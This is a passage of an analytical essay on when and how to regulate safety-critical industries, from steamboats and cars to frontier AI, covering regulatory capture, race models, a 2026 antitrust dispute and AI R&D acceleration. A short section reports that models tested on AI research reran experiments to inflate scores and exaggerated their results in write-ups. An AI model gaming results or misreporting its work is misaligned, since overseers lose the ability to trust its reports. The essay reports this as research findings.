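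Peltzman questioned whether the standards had saved any lives. His 1975 article *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* started from engineering studies, which implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman agreed that the devices protected people in a crash. But a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may choose to drive faster.

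Suppose safety devices would reduce deaths from 120 to 100 if people drove as before. If drivers instead have 20% more crashes, deaths return to 120. Pedestrians are then worse off, because seat belts don't protect them from the extra crashes.

To test this, Peltzman measured how road deaths between 1947 and 1965 varied with income, speed, alcohol use, the number of young drivers and other factors. He used the results to predict deaths after the standards took effect. Actual deaths up to 1972 were about as high as he predicted, so he concluded that drivers had cancelled nearly all of the standards' benefit. His national figures also suggested that fewer people had died inside cars and more outside them.

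Peltzman's argument is hard to dismiss in principle, but his estimate was fragile. In 1972, many cars on the road still predated the standards. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that the deaths outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing quickly for unrelated reasons. When other economists made modest changes to Peltzman's equations, they estimated that the standards had saved a substantial number of lives. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham found some signs that drivers had become less careful, but concluded that the standards' protective effect was much larger.

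Seat-belt laws later provided a better test, because states adopted them at different times. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that greater belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive more dangerously. By contrast, Clifford Winston and colleagues found in 2006 that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

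Drivers probably offset some of the benefit of some devices, but not the benefit of the standards as a whole. In 2015, the federal safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technology had saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That total includes devices that manufacturers would have installed anyway, so it overstates what regulation achieved. But if regulation saved even a small fraction of those lives, that would contradict Peltzman's claim that the net effect was zero.

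### Rules that existed before the invention

An inventor may also have to deal with rules written for older products. *The Effect of Pre-Existing Standards and Regulations on the Development and Diffusion* (2014) examined fifty radically new products since 1850 to see whether such rules slowed them down. It divided each product's history into a development phase, from the invention of the technical principle to the first product for sale, and an adaptation phase, from then until large-scale production.

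Existing standards and regulations were associated with a significantly shorter adaptation phase, but made no significant difference to the length of the development phase. The link was strongest for the most radical products and for those that were part of a larger technical system. A later version of the study, Ortt and Egyedi's *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, gives text messaging as an example. It used a control channel that telephone standards had already defined, so companies did not have to build a new network. Jet engines show the opposite effect. The British and German air forces had organised themselves around propeller aircraft, which left little money for the new engine and few ways to use it.

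This is evidence against the idea that rules always delay new products. It agrees with a wider review, the Innovation Research Caucus's *Standards and Innovation* (2025), which found that standards can reduce uncertainty and help products work together, but can also lock an industry into one technology.

The study gives much weaker support for regulating a new product early. None of the rules it covered was written for the product in question, whereas the Air Commerce Act and the nuclear licences were aimed at a new industry. The study also combined technical standards with regulations, and a standard plug may help a newcomer in ways that a safety licence does not. A product that never reached large-scale production has no adaptation phase to measure, so this method can easily miss inventions that a rule stopped.

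### Disasters, phase or demand

The industry's phase is a poor guide to when these rules arrived. Congress licensed nuclear plants before any company had built one, and regulated cars two generations after the shakeout began. Sudden disasters are a better guide, since five of the nine rules followed one.

Many disasters produced no law, though. Congress considered banning high-pressure steamboat boilers after an explosion in 1824 but did nothing. A railway bridge collapse at Ashtabula, Ohio, killed 86 people in 1876, by McDonald's count, but Congress didn't pass the first federal railway safety law for another 17 years. The disasters that led to the laws of 1838, 1938 and 1962 each helped to pass a bill already before Congress. Supporters of a rule can rarely choose when it passes, but they can decide what the draft contains when the chance comes.

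How people died also seems to have mattered more than how many. Steamboat boilers killed about 88 people per billion person-miles between the two steamboat laws, and cars killed about 182 per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a car may carry several people and the car figure includes pedestrians, but steamboats were plainly not far more dangerous. Yet Congress passed two steamboat laws in 14 years. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators. A steamboat could kill 150 people at once, whereas car crashes killed a few at a time and people usually blamed the drivers.

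Aviation is the clearest exception because the industry itself wanted rules. Aviation companies needed customers' confidence, whereas car makers had millions of customers without federal help. Industry demand also shaped rules that disasters had prompted. Steamboat owners got the government to pay for inspections and license their engineers, and they persuaded Congress to drop the 1838 provision that made an explosion evidence of negligence.

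### Whether early rules did worse

The U.S. steamboat law of 1838 failed and the law of 1852 worked, but this is weaker evidence for waiting to regulate than it seems, because the first law's main faults had little to do with its date. In 1838 Congress could have required water-pressure tests for high-pressure boilers, as France had since the 1820s, and it could have paid the inspectors itself.

The other early rules worked reasonably well. Aviation grew quickly under the 1926 act, and the drug law of 1938 helped prevent a catastrophe in the 1960s. Nuclear licensing has the most mixed record, with very few deaths but high costs. Among the later rules, pressure tests for steamboats worked almost immediately, while the airbag rule took more than 25 years to reach every new car.

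Whether a safety rule succeeded depended mostly on whether inspectors had something definite to check. Officials could measure a boiler's pressure, see whether a coupler locked, load-test a wing or ask for an animal test. Under the 1838 law, however, they had no such test for boilers, and they had to rely on expert judgement about the chance of a reactor accident. Time helps when it produces a better test, as it did for medicines between 1938 and 1962. Several of the early rules show that a government can start with the tests it has and add others later.

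Nine rules are too few to settle the question statistically. They all come from one country, and they are famous partly because they mattered, so the sample probably leaves out forgotten rules that did nothing. Deaths were also falling before several of the laws passed, so it is easy to credit a rule with progress that would have happened anyway.

A more serious problem is that all six industries survived, so the list leaves out any industry that an early rule prevented from developing. A possible example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the low speed limits until 1896, when French and German companies were already selling cars. Historians disagree about how much the act held back British car making, because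 steam carriages also had technical problems and faced heavy road tolls.

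## How safety rules and the number of firms affect each other

A safety rule can reduce the number of firms in an industry, even if nobody intends it to, because part of the cost of complying is the same for firms of every size. A firm has to write the safety plan, run the tests and deal with the auditor whether it has fifty customers or fifty million.

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year, and each developer keeps 30% of its revenue after paying to run its models.

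| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Left after running the models | $15 million | $3 billion |
| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.1% |
| Cost as a share of what was left | 67% | 0.3% |

The small developer has $5 million left for research, and a developer with revenue below $33 million would lose money before doing any research. An early rule can therefore harm competition more than a late one, because the number of small firms peaks before a shakeout.

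The same $10 million compliance cost matters much less at the frontier. In the earlier example based on John Sutton's work, a firm with fixed costs of $50 million needed a sixth of a $1 billion market to survive, and the compliance cost would raise that to a fifth. But where buyers insist on the best model and the leader spends $500 million on research, the share a firm needs rises only from 16.7% to 17%. Compliance costs alone are unlikely to determine how many frontier developers there are.

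Costs that grow with sales do not have this effect. For example, if developers pay damages in proportion to their number of users, they all pay the same share of their revenue.

### How a firm can profit from a rule

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is known as regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses only $10, too little to justify writing to Congress, while each company gains $200 million and can easily afford lobbyists.

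Stigler thought established firms would often use this influence to keep newcomers out. One example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, set up under the 1938 law that gave the American government control over airline routes and fares. By 1971, the board had not allowed any new major airlines to start.

A firm may even support a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that such a rule can increase the firm's profits if it burdens competitors more. In 1968, Oliver Williamson had explained why large American coal mines might welcome high union wages. They used more machinery and less labour than small mines, so a wage rise added less to their cost per ton. If a rise added $1 a ton at large mines and $3 at small ones, and the price of coal rose by $2, the large mines would gain $1 on every ton they still sold.

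The fact that a company would have to obey the rule it proposes is therefore weak evidence of good faith. The rule's effect on its costs compared with its rivals' matters more. Even a rule that helps the leading companies may be worth having if it prevents enough harm.

### Evidence from medicines and personal data

The 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a medicine worked, seem to have hurt small companies most. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas estimated how the FDA's stricter requirements affected research productivity at drug companies of different sizes. Productivity fell drastically at smaller companies and moderately at the largest ones, but the largest gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from lower research productivity.

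An earlier count by Henry Grabowski and John Vernon fits this result. About 50 companies introduced a new chemical drug in the United States in the five years before the amendments, and fewer than half as many did so in a similar period a decade later. Some of the lost products would have been useless, since many older medicines failed the FDA's later review. The drop in the number of innovators is therefore a drawback of the rule, but it doesn't measure the harm to patients.

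The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides a clearer test because it took effect for companies of all sizes on a single day in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and audience-measurement services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, and the concentration of the supplier market rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

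Other effects of the GDPR seem to have been larger. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones. They counted popular and abandoned apps equally, so the estimate probably overstates what users lost. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies in 61 countries by how much business their industries did with the EU. Profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the EU market and by nearly twice as much at small technology companies, but large technology companies showed no significant loss.

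Together, these studies support the claim that costly rules favour large firms, but they do not show that every safety rule does. The American aviation law of 1926, for example, probably helped young airlines by making passengers more willing to trust them.

### Exempting small developers

A law can spare small firms by applying only above a certain size. California's heaviest duties, for instance, start at $500 million in yearly revenue. If compliance cost $10 million, a developer just above that threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on it, compared with 20% for the small developer in the table.

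The threshold might lead some companies to keep their sales just below it. A developer that keeps 30% of each extra dollar of sales has to grow from $500 million to about $533 million to recover the $10 million. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found this behaviour in France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusually large number of firms had 49.

A revenue threshold also misses companies that have money but few sales. A start-up that raises a billion dollars could train a dangerous model before it has any customers. A compute threshold could miss it too if its model, like Kimi K2.5, needed relatively little computation to train.

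*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a similar weakness in Europe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model can also gain ability by reasoning longer after training, but those operations do not clearly count as "cumulative compute used for training", the Act's phrase. The European Commission can also decide on its own initiative that a model poses a systemic risk, but Caputo thinks regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch.

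Regulators could create new bottlenecks, for instance by controlling access to sensitive data. Caputo warns that this could make the industry more concentrated and give companies more opportunities to capture regulators.

Exempting small developers from safety rules may not stop them from losing customers. Websites dropped small suppliers after the GDPR, probably in part because large suppliers seemed legally safer. A bank might likewise prefer an AI model that has passed a government test, even if the law exempted its usual supplier. Letting exempt developers take the test voluntarily, with a public subsidy, would address this problem better than the exemption alone.

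### Whether more rivals means less caution

The number of firms also affects how much a safety rule has to accomplish. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s from 0 (disaster is certain if that team wins) to 1 (disaster is impossible if it wins). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

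A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With n equal teams, each one wins with probability 1/n, so a little extra safety is worth 1/n to the team that adds it. But it also lowers that team's chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to an equally careful rival costs the team e × s. Setting 1/n equal to e × s/μ gives

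s = μ/(n × e)

or 1 if the result is larger. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams would choose complete safety. Five teams would choose only 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster.

Teams choose different safety levels when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1). If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case for the same values of μ and e.

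| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk. When e is only 0.05 and each team knows just its own capability, the risk falls from 37% with two teams to 31% with five. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and it uses some of that advantage to be careful.

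The percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, one team wins everything, safety work always slows a team down, the teams cannot make agreements, and no customer, court or regulator rewards caution. Changing any of these assumptions could make a crowded race much safer.

In the model, when capabilities are public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, and the number of rivals matters only because the lead tends to be smaller when there are more of them. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.05 gives a safety level of 0.1, whether there is one rival or twenty. A shakeout that left two evenly matched developers would therefore do little to reduce the pressure to neglect safety. The leading AI developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, which is close to the model's worst case.

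In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue on economic grounds that competition may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a dominant producer would bear more of the consequences of its own accidents. But they expect concentration to increase regulatory capture and to spread the same faults through the economy when everyone uses the same few models. They suggest regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with required quality and safety standards, and keeping the market open to challengers.

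### When rivalry makes products safer

Competition can reward safety if buyers want it and can recognise it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety as well as ability. For example, a business choosing a model to handle customer records has good reason to pay more for one that doesn't leak them.

A firm has much less reason to pay for protection that benefits strangers than for protection that benefits its customers. Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York and found that garages with more nearby competitors passed a larger share of vehicles. Drivers wanted to pass, and the people breathing the exhaust were not the garage's customers. Similarly, a frontier model that refuses to help with a biological weapon mostly protects people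 who are not the developer's customers.

Airlines are an intermediate case, because passengers care about crashes but cannot inspect an engine. Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. This suggests that a regulator should worry about financial strain as well as the number of rivals, since an AI developer short of money has a reason to skip tests even in a market with only two or three firms.

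A small group of strong companies can also resist rules more effectively. American car makers were few, rich and well organised when they fought the airbag requirement for two decades. If there had been hundreds of small manufacturers, regulators would have had more factories to visit but might have faced weaker opposition in Washington.

### More developers, more to inspect

A crowded industry may be harder to oversee even if its companies are no more careless. A testing agency with 100 specialists could assign 20 to each of five developers but only two to each of fifty.

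Caputo explains how frontier AI might become this crowded. If pretraining stopped producing better models, the leaders would stop improving and others would catch up. The leaders would buy fewer chips, so computing power would become cheaper. Researchers might leave to start their own companies, and investors might spread their money over many uncertain ventures. Caputo concludes that this less concentrated industry would be more expensive to monitor and more likely to produce risks that no regulator had noticed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, might not have enough experts to cover it.

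The premise looks wrong so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But the argument about oversight does not depend on why the number of developers rises. Cheaper training or better open-weight models could also increase it.

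Caputo suggests that regulators could then track methods for improving models instead of tracking companies, since there are likely to be fewer methods than developers using them. They could also group similar models and check each group as a whole. This would fail if a small team found a new method that nobody was watching.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down together

When only a few firms matter, they can agree quickly, whether on safety or prices. This is why agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law, a problem the leading AI developers encountered in 2026.

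Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Every developer might prefer that all of them slowed down, but one that slowed alone could lose customers to the others. On 12 September, Amodei proposed a solution in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but limiting the pace of progress would require coordination, and some forms of coordination would need government support. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations.

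The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported the proposals the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they had been doing so for several weeks.

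On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

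The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must do more than describe rivals acting alike, and public praise for an essay may show little more than that. The weeks of private cooperation could be better evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. Lobbying carries less legal risk, because the Court held in 1965, in a case about the coal-mine wages that interested Williamson, that companies may jointly seek government action even if it would harm competitors.

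If the companies agreed to slow down, a safety motive might not excuse them under antitrust law. An engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

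### How much cooperation the law already allows

Much safety work doesn't slow anything down. For example, two developers can test each other's models or share news of a cyberattack without limiting what customers can buy. In a comment to the US antitrust agencies, the Mercatus Center argues that the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Sharing test results usually wouldn't harm consumers, but an agreement to delay new models might.

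Lehane said that OpenAI did not expect to need a waiver, and pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information for safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also concludes that firms can do more joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can still discourage companies from cooperating in ways that a court would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a possible example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models but included only publicly released ones. Antitrust concerns may have kept them from testing unreleased models, though they also had commercial reasons to keep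 those secret.

There is also less official advice on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies withdrew their long-standing guidelines at the end of the Biden administration and did not ask for views on a replacement until February 2026.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a specific plan in advance. One warned that industries had long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly because the developers had shown that they would not put safety first. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and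 published their answers without names or a count, so the survey is useful for its arguments but is a poor measure of professional opinion.

A review letter looks like the better remedy for joint testing, because it can cover one plan and the agencies can withdraw it later. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, because customers could still sue and the 1978 ruling would still apply.

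### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller companies and many officials suspected that the leaders wanted to limit competition. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the developer Cohere, called their request "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", because the companies were seeking barriers to entry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the request as a ruse. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that critics feared a slowdown would strengthen the leaders just as others were trying to catch up.

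Critics are especially suspicious of Amodei's position because Anthropic has so much to lose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process too expensive for any generic to pass. It objects especially to letting the government block models that fail a safety test, which it describes as a restriction on open-source developers.

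The developers reject the charge. In an exchange on X, Amodei called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one, and said that many people see regulation as a limit on corporate power. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of only the top developers. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would normally want them to pay for audits too.

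A slowdown's effect on competition depends on which firms it applies to. Suppose the nearest follower is six months behind. If only the leaders pause for six months, the follower catches up and the leaders lose their advantage. If a law limits every firm to the same rate of progress, the follower stays six months behind. If every developer must pass an expensive test before release, the gap could widen because the follower has less money to spend on testing. The critics' argument that slowdowns entrench the leaders is therefore strong against the last two arrangements but weak against a pause by the leaders alone.

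Leading firms could also profit from a joint slowdown even if it kept no competitors out. If the six firms in the $10 billion example based on Sutton's work all agreed to halve their research budgets, each would save $250 million a year without losing customers to the others. Even companies that sincerely wanted the slowdown for safety could profit from it, unless they spent the savings on safety research and let outsiders check that they had.

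The exemption's political prospects looked poor that autumn. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July to ease safety cooperation, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. But President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. A limit set by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement. Legislators, rather than the leading developers, would also decide which of the developers' rivals the limit covered.

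## Where AI departs from earlier industries

The steamboat law of 1852 regulated a boiler design that had already settled. A similar law for AI may take effect after the product has changed. This speed of change is one of five ways AI may break the historical pattern.

| What may be different | What held in earlier industries | Closest precedent | Effect on the timing of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
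| Speed | Products changed little while legislators wrote a law | Computer chips | Earlier start, with fewer fixed details |
| AI doing AI research | People did the research, so leads grew slowly | Chips designed with computers | Earlier, if it happens |
| Copying | A firm that closed stopped making its product | Encryption software | Earlier, before release |
| State involvement | Firms that lost money left | Car makers, nuclear power | Pulls both ways |
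| Catastrophic accidents | Society survived the accident and passed a law | Genetic engineering in the 1970s | Earlier, for the worst dangers |

### Models change faster than laws

METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The task length grew about 1,400-fold, doubling every four to five months.

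The European Union's AI Act moved far more slowly. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. California's frontier AI law moved faster, going from introduction to signature in about nine months in 2025, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

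Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, and the length of task that models can do doubles every four months. If a law takes three years to write and apply, that length will double nine times, a 512-fold increase. Legislators would have to start when models could manage only 20-minute tasks, which was in 2023 or 2024 by Clark's figures. If the law took nine months, they could wait until models managed 35-hour tasks.

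Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, and task length is only a rough guide to danger. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models still lagged on tasks that call for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to be speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three measures but not on a fourth, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

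Computer chips also improved rapidly and steadily, with transistor counts doubling about every two years for decades. But if a law took three years to reach enforcement, those counts would grow less than threefold in that time. AI's faster pace is a good reason to start legislating earlier and to keep exact figures out of the statute, since they may be obsolete by the time inspectors use them.

### AI that does AI research

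In Klepper's model, large firms gain more from research, but each firm's skill at research is fixed. AI developers might be able to increase theirs through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A better model would then also speed up later progress.

With the square-root curve used earlier to illustrate Klepper's model, a firm's net gain from research is proportional to the square of the product of its skill and its output. A developer with four times the output of an equally skilled rival gains 16 times as much. If the developer's own AI doubles its skill and the rival has nothing similar, it gains 64 times as much. If it sells the same AI to everyone, both firms' skill doubles and the ratio returns to 16. Automated research would therefore widen a lead mainly while a developer kept its best model to itself.

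The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal Anthropic data that outsiders rarely see. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If both figures are right, progress without that assistance would have been about 20% faster than in the earlier period.

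Outsiders can't check these estimates properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

OpenAI's evidence is more open but less direct. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. Loss is a logarithm, so the number of options a model was effectively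 choosing between shrank by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

This shows that OpenAI's pretraining improved faster, but not that AI was the cause. A simpler explanation, which gw (2026) gives in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. The test data were also limited, so the sharp bend may partly be a measurement artefact.

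Anthropic's acceleration also has a rival explanation, which is that the company may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous collection of posts begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI's loss figures complicate this explanation because they show another acceleration in 2026, but broader capability scores show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

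The next year or so should help distinguish between these explanations. If gw is right, loss should soon fall more slowly, because a backlog of old ideas runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, loss should keep falling rapidly.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could do a whole research project. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

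Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which let lucky results inflate their scores, and their write-ups exaggerated their achievements. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably memorised the human paper, did better but still fell short of the original result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. New models came out before Owen and Bye had finished writing up their test, so they had the same trouble keeping pace with AI as legislators do.

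AI could still speed up research substantially despite these failures. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it almost instant. The project then finishes about twice as fast, but better coding can't speed it up further because people still do the other half. A larger speed-up would require AI to choose questions and judge results, which models did badly. Thomas Kwa reaches a similar figure from a different starting point in one of METR's *Notes* (2026), arguing that an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day plausibly means that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

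Computers have helped engineers design the next generation of chips for about half a century without causing runaway progress. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI would depart from this pattern if it did the work of the extra researchers as well as providing their tools.

The evidence so far supports preparing for automated research, but not assuming that it has arrived. If it does arrive, the case for early rules is strong, because several generations of models could appear during one session of Congress and the leading developer could gain a lead that its rivals can't close. People who disagree about the likely pace agree on this danger. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes for Anthropic that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without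 human oversight". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, but writes in an online note that a closed loop of self-improvement would be a better target for regulation than compute thresholds.

### Products that outlive their makers

When a tyre company closed, the tyres it had sold soon wore out. An open-weight model doesn't wear out and anyone can copy it, so it can stay in use after its developer leaves the industry.

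This has already happened on a small scale. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and other users posted copies. Two of those copies received 3.5% of all downloads of models posted in the year to August 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

The largest share of those downloads, 16.4%, went to a community that repackages other organisations' models. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%. Longpre and colleagues describe new intermediaries that compress models to run on cheaper machines or adapt them for special uses. A safety rule that covered only the original developers would miss these groups. Anyone trying to fix an abandoned model might also lack information about it, because models with available training data fell from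 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Open models are also close behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmark scores to put the gap at about three months on 3 December. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that the best open-weight model matched the top closed models from six to seven months earlier.

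A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have only three to seven months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Even California's nine-month law would arrive too late. This is a reason to give a regulator the necessary powers in advance, at least for dangers that nobody could reverse after release. The delay also makes closed models useful as an early warning.

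The short lag between closed and open models weakens the case for expensive rules that apply only to closed developers, since such rules would delay a dangerous ability by a few months at most. Computing costs provide some protection because few people can afford to run the largest open models at high volume, but the intermediaries are working to lower those costs.

Encryption software provides a precedent. Philip Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, and it spread around the world despite American export controls. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996, but by then nobody could have recalled the copies. Few people now regard the spread of strong encryption as a disaster, so the example also supports those who think governments exaggerate the danger of open software.

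### Governments with a stake in developers

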